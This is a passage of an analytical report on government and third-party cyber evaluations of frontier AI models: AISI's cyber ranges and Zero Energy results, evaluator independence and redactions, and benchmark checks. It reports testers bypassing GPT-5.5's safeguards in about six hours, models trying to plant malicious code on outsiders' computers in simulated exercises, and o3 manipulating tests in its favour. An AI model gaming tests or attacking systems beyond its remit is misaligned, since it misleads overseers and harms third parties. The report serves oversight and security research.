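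Mythos Preview's ten runs were uneven. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it took, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 averaged over all its runs. (The comparison is a little unfair to Mythos Preview, since it leaves out that model's three best runs and none of Opus's.) Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from the runs it completed. For a warning, those runs matter more than the average, because an attacker who stops halfway through a network has usually achieved much less than one who takes it over.

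AISI averaged five runs on the expert tasks, with up to 50 million tokens each, and allowed up to 100 million tokens on the ranges. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100 million limit. AISI had explicitly directed the model to attack, so the report does not show what it would do unprompted.

AISI wrote that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking "weakly defended" enterprise systems on its own, if they were also small and vulnerable and the attacker was already inside the network. Nearly every phrase reflects a condition or result of the test. AISI wrote "at least" because the model was still improving at the token limit. "Weakly defended" reflects a range with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. "Enterprise" means ordinary office IT, and the model had failed on Cooling Tower, the range with industrial controls. AISI included the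 condition about network access because the model started inside the network.

Those qualifications let a company judge whether the result applies to it, by asking whether it is small and weakly defended and whether an intruder could already be inside. Without them, the result becomes "AI can hack companies", which is roughly true but too vague to be much use.

AISI therefore advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control access, configure their systems securely and keep thorough logs. It referred them to Cyber Essentials, an NCSC scheme for protecting organisations against common online threats. It also expected other developers to build models with similar abilities, so organisations needed these protections even though Anthropic was limiting this model to a few partners.

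A security consultant would have given all the same advice in 2016, and AISI itself pointed out that Cyber Essentials is meant for common threats whether or not AI is involved. The lack of novelty is a fair criticism if a warning is meant to tell people something they didn't know, but less fair if it is meant to change their priorities. Many organisations know they should install updates faster but haven't done so, and AISI had given them evidence that delay was becoming riskier.

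AISI also wrote that testers, itself included, would soon be unable to distinguish between the best models using ranges without defences, because those ranges would be too easy. It promised harder ones with active monitoring and real-time response.

### GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos checkpoint

On 30 April AISI published its report on a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which reached a similar level. The South Korean site DigitalToday gives the main figures. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on the hardest set of capture-the-flag tasks, against 68.6 for Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and failed on Cooling Tower. It also took 10 minutes 22 seconds to solve one reverse-engineering task, which means working out how a finished program functions without its source code. AISI estimated that a human expert might need about 12 hours.

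These results were close to those for Mythos Preview, but the warning differed in two ways. GPT-5.5 was already generally available, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out on the day, while Mythos Preview was not. It was also the second model this capable within a month, and it came from a rival developer, so the results looked like a trend rather than a peculiarity of one company. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thought hacking ability was increasingly a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. If so, a developer could produce a dangerous hacking model unintentionally.

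AISI's capability figures for GPT-5.5 don't show what the public version would do for an ordinary user, because that version has safeguards. AISI also tested those safeguards, and in about six hours its testers found a method that bypassed them and drew dangerous answers to every malicious prompt they had prepared. OpenAI then issued a patch, but a configuration problem prevented a final check of whether it worked. Because the model was already on sale, the safeguard results may have been more urgent than the capability figures.

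The two April reports give different capture-the-flag scores for Mythos Preview, 73 per cent and 68.6 per cent. AISI probably averaged over a slightly different set of tasks, or ran the model again and got a slightly different result, since the model is very unlikely to have got worse within the month. AISI ran each task five times in the first report, and the later scores may come from 21 tasks run five times each, or 105 runs. Mythos Preview's 68.6 per cent would then be 72 successes, and GPT-5.5's 71.4 per cent would be 75. On the same guess, 73 per cent would be 77 successes, and chance could easily produce a gap of five successes in 105 runs. GPT-5.5's apparent lead over Mythos Preview would be only three, so AISI's two reports are best read as showing a tie.

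In May, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which it had received after publishing its first report. The table compares the results.

| Test | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest capture-the-flag tasks | 73%, later given as 68.6% | 71.4% | – |
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10, given as 3 of 10 in May | 6 of 10 |
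| Cooling Tower | Not solved | Not solved | 3 of 10 |

With so few runs, the change from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement. The Cooling Tower result is more interesting because no model had finished it before. In April, a reader could have found the model's failure there somewhat reassuring, though AISI had cautioned against this. A few weeks later that was no longer possible, even though Anthropic hadn't released a model with a new name.

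According to The Decoder, Anthropic's partners received the newer checkpoint, so the April report described a weaker version than the one those companies came to use. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can change its estimates considerably. A warning's findings about what a model can do tend to stay true, but the limits it reports usually go out of date once someone tests the next checkpoint.

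### How AISI built Zero Energy

Both of AISI's ranges had been solved, so it needed the harder ones it had promised. It spent five months designing, building and securing one of these, Zero Energy, and published the first results on 1 December 2026.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest account of its design. AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The network has three Active Directory forests, one each for the company's corporate, management and research sides. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and a forest is a self-contained installation of it, so an intruder who takes over one doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators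 use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and the computers run endpoint protection software, which looks for malicious activity and can block it.

Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route in. AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team says in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the aim is to find out whether a model can discover and exploit a path through a network whose designers had already considered the likely threats and had the design reviewed. A model that solves Zero Energy has found a path that several groups of professionals either hadn't noticed or hadn't closed.

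Each model started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. It had a connection to the network but no login and no internet access. AISI asked it to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research domain, and gave no hints about how to do so. A hash is the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password, and an attacker who has this one can take control of that domain's Windows systems.

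| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Those figures made headlines, but the model's typical run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Some coverage also contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI had spent. As Thesis9 points out, this compares the time to pass a test with the time to build it, and doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed.

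Both Astra models succeeded every time, but the newer one was nearly three times as fast and cost about 40 per cent as much. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

The Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The new range's design may partly explain it, since a model has little need to do original research when the designers have left a way in.

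AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. They support one of the two criteria, either of which is enough for the rating: attacking a hardened target from a high-level goal. They are much weaker evidence on the other, which concerns zero-days across many real-world critical systems, because Zero Energy is one small simulated network.

### The caveats, and which way they point

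AISI spent a good part of its technical report on caveats, several of which mean that a real attack would be harder. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The range had automatic protection but no security team, so the test couldn't show whether the models would avoid detection on a live network or keep their access for long. The software's security updates dated from before September 2026. The models also only had to recover one password hash, which is a narrower goal than stealing a company's research or shutting it down.

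AISI had turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well inside the simulation, including Credential Guard, and this probably deserves more attention than it got. Credential Guard is designed to stop an intruder from stealing credentials stored in a Windows machine's memory, which is a common way of moving from one computer to the next. It doesn't protect the central database of accounts, where the administrator's hash would normally be, so the models might well have succeeded anyway. But a company that uses Credential Guard has a defence that the models didn't face.

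The effects of other differences are harder to judge. The simulated network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins. A smaller network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search. It had no real users, so the models couldn't trick anyone with a fake email or find a password that a careless employee had left lying about.

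The setup error matters most. The range's router was misconfigured, which let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. The model could then reach protected internal services and the domain controllers, the servers that check everyone's logins, without first breaking into any outward-facing machine. AISI said this effectively meant starting from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold.

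All 23 successes are good evidence that the Astra models can get from a foothold to control of a hardened network, but the error makes them poor evidence that the models can get in from outside. More runs wouldn't have helped, because every run would have had the same faulty router. In April AISI had restricted its conclusion to networks where the attacker already had access. Zero Energy was supposed to test more than that, but the error largely prevented it.

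Even with the misconfigured router, the models had no login and had to discover that they could disguise their connections. Real networks also contain misconfigured routers, so a range with an unintended mistake may even be more realistic than a perfect one. But these runs don't show how the models would have done without the mistake. AISI plans to separate the two questions in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

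Other caveats suggest that the models could do better with better software around them, a larger budget or a human steering them. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". They are a minimum for the models' general ability, but not for attacks from outside on real companies, because the safeguards, the missing defenders and the router all inflated the results.

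AISI did narrow its claim, writing that the models could compromise "a more secure network" without human help. The target in April had been weakly defended, and about seven months later it was fairly well defended. The advice this time came mainly from the NCSC, which urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A reader who saw only the test results would have learned the finding, its conditions and its limits, but would have needed the NCSC's advice to know how to respond.

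### Four days of testing

The Zero Energy runs with GPT-6.2 Astra took place between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's system card is dated 17 November, and the model launched at about the same time. AISI published its findings on 1 December, 18 days after the testing ended and about two weeks after the launch.

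AISI must have had several of the twelve runs going at once, presumably on separate copies of the network. The median run took 15.4 hours, so half of the runs took at least that long, and none took less than 5.3 hours. Together they needed at least 124 hours, but four full days are only 96 hours.

A short period of access can still allow a large test if the evaluator can afford enough computers, but it limits how long each run can last. GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours would fit into a four-day window, but a model that needed five days to break in would appear to have failed. As ranges get harder and runs get longer, a few days of testing before launch will more often be enough to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it isn't.

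### Whether a warning can come after release

A report published after a model's release still counts as a warning if some of its readers can do something to prevent attacks made with such models. The harm comes from a successful attack, not from the release itself, and at the start of December most of the attacks that people might make hadn't happened.

Companies with networks to defend are the most obvious readers of that kind. They can install updates, turn on protections such as Credential Guard and check whether anyone would notice an intruder overnight. The three reports differ a lot in how much of a head start they gave these companies. In April, most defenders could read about Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still restricting it to its partners. When the reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out, anyone who wanted to misuse those models could already sign up for them.

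But the model they could sign up for had its safeguards on. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The more permissive version goes only to approved security users, whom OpenAI still monitors. In that sense, the model AISI tested still hasn't reached the general public. A criminal would have to get round the safeguards, steal an approved user's login, or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability.

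If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, they will match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. Anyone will be able to download those models and remove their safeguards. A report published in December 2026 would therefore give a company planning its security budget several months' warning. This is probably the best argument for publishing even after a model's launch.

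Attackers can also read the reports and learn that a run costs around $168 and which model to try first. This is a real drawback of publishing, but probably a small one, because OpenAI had already announced that the model was "Critical" for cybersecurity, and anybody with a few hundred dollars could run their own experiments. A company that has never thought about AI-assisted attacks is much less likely than an attacker to discover the risk without the reports.

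A late warning can also help other developers and lawmakers. A rival lab learns roughly what its own next model may be able to do, and can start building safeguards for it before training finishes. Legislators deciding whether to make testing compulsory have a concrete case to debate.

The warning came too late for anyone but the developer and government to use it before the launch, as with the joint tests of 2024. In mid-November, customers, journalists and members of Parliament didn't know that the model had broken into Zero Energy in all twelve attempts, so they couldn't ask whether the safeguards were strong enough for a model that could do this.

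## Whether evaluators are free to publish what they find

AISI published its Zero Energy findings about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra launched. AISI may have needed the time to check its results, or OpenAI may have asked it to wait. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what AISI agreed to in return for access to the model.

An evaluator's independence depends on who pays it, who grants it access, who chooses the tests and who controls publication. An organisation is often independent in some of these ways but not others. Taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute, which chooses its own tests but needs the developer's permission to test a closed model before release. In 2024 the institute said that outside evaluators' freedom to choose which risks to test was one reason to trust them.

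METR, a non-profit evaluator, took no payment from Anthropic for an assessment it carried out there between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR chose its own methods, but Anthropic could refuse its requests for information. OpenAI likewise describes the outside testing it arranges as open-ended and says it lets teams use their own methods.

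Evaluators can probably escape dependence on a funder more easily than dependence on a company for model access. An evaluator that loses a funder can look for another, but only its developer can give access to an unreleased model.

### How a finding reaches the public

When AISI publishes its own report, as it did on Zero Energy, readers get the finding with the caveats AISI thinks they need. If the finding appears in the developer's system card instead, the developer decides how to present it, and even an accurate summary can omit what the tester considered most important. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that its system cards report findings from outside testers, including the British and American institutes, "where possible and relevant".

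Testers can guard against this by publishing their own accounts. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, lists on its *Scheming research* page what it assessed and found for developers' system cards, including OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI also pools results across models, and Hurel and colleagues note that its trends report drew on tests of 30 models over two years. Pooled results show how fast abilities are growing, but a company choosing a chatbot needs to know which model had the weak safeguards. In 2024 AISI did publish separate results for four large language models, but without naming them.

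Some findings never become public. Evaluators may tell only the developer, which may then fix the problem, or they may pass the finding to other parts of government. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved what non-public information the public version could contain.

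### Drafts and redactions

Developers often see a report before the public does. They can correct mistakes and catch details that would help criminals, but also argue for gentler wording. In 2025 Anthropic sent METR drafts of a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR asked for more evidence, and both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions. Readers of the final versions couldn't see every change each side had persuaded the other to make.

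METR dealt with this better the following spring. It reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published two versions of its review, one covering the section as originally written and the other accounting for changes Anthropic planned to make. METR recommended that readers use the original. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions.

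Redaction is harder to work around. In autumn 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still give its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

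Because of that right to disclose, readers can learn something from the redactions. METR stated in its spring report on four companies that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Readers who compare that statement with the one in the autumn report know that they have to take much more on trust in the autumn report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR acknowledged that readers were relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

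### The dependence argument

The argument that evaluators can't be trusted to criticise developers usually runs like this:

1. An evaluator needs access to a model to do its work.
2. The developer can withdraw that access.
3. So the evaluator has a reason to soften what it publishes.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and is socially close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also work. Gyges argues that accountants with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

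The first two steps are plainly true for closed models, as AISI learned when it wasn't given access to Mythos 5.1. The third gives evaluators a motive but doesn't show that they act on it. If they consistently acted on it, there should be few published findings that are unwelcome to developers, but there are several.

In April 2025 METR complained publicly about having little time to test OpenAI's o3, and reported that the model tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied compromising on safety, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

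Anthropic argued in a report that its models posed very little risk from automating research. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to be much use. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as a "no".

The autumn assessment showed that Anthropic's public statements differed from what it had written privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than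 two".

AISI has published unwelcome findings too. It reported that its testers got past GPT-5.5's safeguards in about six hours, and that in simulated exercises Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra often tried to plant malicious code on outsiders' computers.

These cases are also evidence about how often developers carry out the threat in step 2. OpenAI signed up METR for new work in November 2026, 19 months after the complaint about o3. Anthropic gave METR more access after the critical review in May. It left AISI out in September, a month after AISI's report on the Mythos 5 incident, but the reported reason was a request from the White House. Developers seem to tolerate a good deal of criticism, perhaps because they would look worse if they dropped a critic.

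But none of these findings was a recommendation against releasing a model. In May METR objected only to Anthropic's argument that the risk was very low. It agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. Anthropic "broadly" agreed with the autumn conclusions. Publishing a report before launch that a model was too dangerous to sell would be a much harder test of evaluators' freedom.

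The number of findings evaluators publish also doesn't show how many they withheld. Evaluators who have published five damaging findings may have made only those five, or may have made fifty and withheld the rest. Softened wording is just as hard to detect, because readers don't see the evaluator's first draft.

Medical researchers partly solve this problem by registering clinical trials before they begin, so others can notice if the results never appear. A public list of the models AISI has tested would serve the same purpose, but the British government won't provide one. In January 2026 it refused to disclose which companies had given AISI early access, and the minister added that AISI aims to publish results "where possible", according to Hansard. Without a list, outsiders can't work out how often AISI tests a model and doesn't publish the results.

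### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

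In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme that followed appeared much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

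Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. The non-profit takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the full report. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

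| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of the company's own risk assessors | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Material in preset categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
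| What the evaluator can reveal about the limits | In the autumn assessment, whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table. OpenAI has said these first assessments focus on models in training and internal use. If Transluce found deceptive behavior in a model that OpenAI's staff were already using, it could tell OpenAI and the board's committee, but it could not tell the public unless OpenAI later released the model.

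Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The rule protects OpenAI from having a junior engineer's mistaken guess published. It may also prevent Apollo from publishing something embarrassing that an employee reveals, if that employee is the only source and OpenAI won't confirm it. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its own limits as an essential part of the deal.

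METR will be able to set its own priorities when it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work, but he also cites a report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for over $5 billion.

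Anthropic's terms look better on access and at least as good on publication. But METR's autumn assessment began two months before Anthropic announced those terms, and the right to redact any non-public information is much broader than a right to redact only within set categories. METR's next report from inside the company should make it clearer how narrow those categories are.

### The terms a public body has

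AISI has published much less about its own terms than Transluce has. The minister's answer in January commits AISI to an aim, but leaves open who decides what is possible and whether a developer can insist on removing material. AISI has named companies and published results that embarrassed them, which suggests it has a fair amount of freedom, but those reports don't show what it agreed to leave out.

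AISI also depends on ministers in a way METR doesn't, because it is part of a government department. Ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain may prefer reports that draw little attention. As part of a department, AISI is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, but exemptions for national security, commercial interests and information given in confidence could cover much of what a developer shares.

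Being part of the government helps AISI when a finding has to stay secret, because it can pass the finding to the NCSC or the intelligence agencies, which can act on it without publishing anything. If an evaluator inside a company has to leave a finding out of its report, the only people who hear of it may be the company's employees and board members.

### When secrecy is justified

Secrecy is easiest to defend for details that would help an attacker, such as the exact prompts that get past a model's safeguards or an unfixed software flaw. Readers rarely need those details. For example, they can judge GPT-5.5's safeguards from AISI's published results without seeing the testers' method. There is also less reason to withhold the method once the developer has fixed the weakness, so delaying publication is often enough.

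The same reasoning doesn't justify refusing to list the models AISI has tested. A list could reveal an unannounced product, but the question in January concerned models already on sale. Knowing that AISI had tested one of them wouldn't help anyone attack it. But a list would reveal which companies had not cooperated, and a government that relies on their goodwill may prefer not to embarrass them.

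Anthropic gave a commercial reason for its redactions in the autumn, saying that the information could help other developers go faster. This is also partly a safety reason if faster rivals make the race more dangerous, but any company would say the same about its trade secrets. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Other researchers can't correct a method if they can't see the evidence behind it.

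A company can keep evidence from its rivals and still let an outside evaluator check it. In November Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company couldn't give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). A committee of MPs may not be the best place for a company's trade secrets, and few MPs could check the analysis. AISI could, and it already handles Anthropic's unredacted transcripts under agreed terms. If Anthropic showed AISI the full report, AISI could tell Parliament whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence, without publishing any of that evidence.

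## How a warning is checked

Readers who can't see an evaluator's evidence can still check its conclusions in four main ways, each of which lets them answer a different question.

- Repeating the test shows whether the result came from luck. It can't show whether the test resembles a real attack.
- Comparing the result with other tests shows whether the model is good at hacking generally or only at one evaluator's exercises. It can't correct a fault that all the tests share, such as a lack of defenders.
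- Asking people who have used the model on real systems shows whether the ability is useful outside a test. But users rarely run controlled comparisons, and some have reasons to praise the model.
- Watching later events shows whether the harm arrives. This is slow, and the warning itself may have led people to prevent the harm.

### Repeating the test

Outsiders can't repeat most of AISI's hacking tests, because AISI keeps many of its tasks private and developers control access to the models. AISI can repeat them, but if it uses the same equipment, it will also repeat any mistakes in the setup. For instance, all 23 successes on Zero Energy came from a network with the same faulty router.

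Public benchmarks are easier to check. In ExploitBench, models try to attack 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The benchmark's makers publish the full runs so that anyone can read what each model did. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the published runs don't include the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners. For that version, outsiders have only the summary scores on the benchmark's website.

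### Epoch AI's comparison of fifteen benchmarks

In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find on Mythos Preview's hacking ability. It began with about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build an exploit, a working attack on a known flaw.

The review used a modified version of the group's general capability index because the models had taken different tests. A simple average of their scores would have been misleading, since 50 per cent on a hard test can be more impressive than 90 per cent on an easy one. The index gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumes that the model's expected score is *S*(*a*(*C* − *D*)), where *S* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the scores at once gives a single estimate of *C* for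 each model, even if no two models took exactly the same tests.

On this scale, Mythos Preview reached a level in April that the trend since early 2025 would have reached about 7 months later, in about November. The 90 per cent interval for this lead is 3 to 13 months, so the jump was probably real but its size is very uncertain. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

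The review gives two reasons why many people had thought the two models were about equal. Some testers had used the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the much stronger version that Anthropic's partners received in April. Several older benchmarks had also become too easy, so both models scored near the maximum, and the gap became clear only on newer, harder tests.

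The review is a less independent check on AISI's warning than it appears. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four tests, including AISI's own cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench, which Anthropic built and ran. SCONE-Bench consists of 405 Ethereum smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview exploited all of them, but its training data may have included accounts of some of the thefts.

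The other two tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, provide more independent support. ExploitGym contains 898 real flaws, but its makers estimated that only 60 to 70 per cent could give an attacker full control. Epoch AI therefore treated 65 per cent as a perfect score, and found that its results didn't depend much on this choice.

The benchmarks also differed in how they scored attempts. Some used a model's average success rate on a single attempt, while others allowed 8, 12 or 16 attempts and counted the task as solved if any of them worked. The fitting method can correct for much of this difference by treating the multiple-attempt benchmarks as easier, but it can't make up for what the benchmarks don't test, and only one of them was explicitly about defence.

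### Finding flaws

The evidence for a leap is weaker for finding flaws, which an attacker has to do before exploiting them. Epoch AI found no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to be useful. The closest test was a private one from Anthropic that mixes finding and exploiting. Mythos Preview triggered a crash in 76.7 per cent of cases, compared with 61.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

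The review therefore examined what happened when companies used the model. Anthropic had given it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of published flaws rated high or critical was 142 per cent above its 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May.

The number of flaws found through Glasswing is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in free credits for using it. The number depends on how hard people look as well as on how good their tools are. A company that spent the same amount on an older model might have found many of the same flaws. Testing this would require running both models over the same code with the same budget, and none of the Glasswing reports in the review includes such a comparison.

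The partners' own accounts were mostly favourable:

- Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new classes of flaw.
- Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, reported that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. It also got few false alarms.
- Amazon's cloud business, AWS, considered it better than earlier models, even on some of the company's best-tested code.
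- Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, estimated that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. It was counting OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's.

These companies were Anthropic's partners and had free use of the model, so they weren't neutral. But they know their own code well, and a publicist wouldn't have added Mozilla's remark about new classes of flaw.

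The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were less impressed. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in their code and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good, since curl's maintainers had reportedly used several of them. That is plausible, but curl is also one of the most heavily checked programs in the world. Even an excellent model would find few flaws if few remained, so the case is weak evidence of how Mythos Preview would do on ordinary code.

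AISLE, a start-up, objected that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program, depending on how much of the code the model has to search.

Tests by the security firm XBOW help a little, because they compared several models on the same tasks. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview found flaws in V8's sandbox, where earlier models had produced only false alarms. But XBOW rated it "mediocre" at judging whether commands were safe to run. The model also did worse when it had no live system to experiment on than when it had no source code. Many real flaws come from how a company has configured its software, and a model that only reads code will miss them.

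Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and ranked flaws better. Those gains matter because people have to check every report. Epoch's findings support AISI's April warning, which was about carrying out attacks, better than they support the popular version, that the model could suddenly find flaws no other tool could.

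### AISI's trend and what followed

AISI's estimates of how quickly hacking ability was growing can also be checked against later models. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, so small changes in *d* make a big difference to the yearly growth.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
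| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| METR's software tasks, with Mythos Preview | 4 months | 8 times |

AISI calculated the last two figures from METR's results. They are useful because METR uses different tasks, on software engineering in general, and still gets a similar answer. The two organisations' results are not fully independent, since they test many of the same models.

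By a rough calculation, Mythos Preview far exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, could reliably do hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Mythos Preview appeared a little over six months later. Growth at the rate AISI estimated in November would have raised the 16 minutes to about 28 by then, and growth at its February rate to about 40. Under the same token limit, Mythos Preview reliably solved tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

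The comparison is slightly biased against the trends, because AISI fitted them to the best model at each date and Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line. That bias is far too small to explain the gap. But AISI can't measure the gap precisely, because the newest models completed nearly all the tasks.

AISI underestimated the pace twice within about six months, and a government that had planned around its November figure would have been badly underprepared. These errors count against the suspicion that AISI exaggerates, though two errors don't prove that it habitually underestimates. AISI wrote that it couldn't tell whether the latest jump was a new trend or a one-off.

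### Flaws and attacks in 2026

In April, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI uncovered old flaws, The Record reported. Later events confirmed the forecast. Microsoft had averaged about 100 security advisories a month before June. It issued 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje and Younan, 2026), a post from Cisco's security research group, Talos.

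Attacks grew more slowly than discoveries. The table compares 2025 with 2026. The zero-day figures count only flaws that attackers actually used.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
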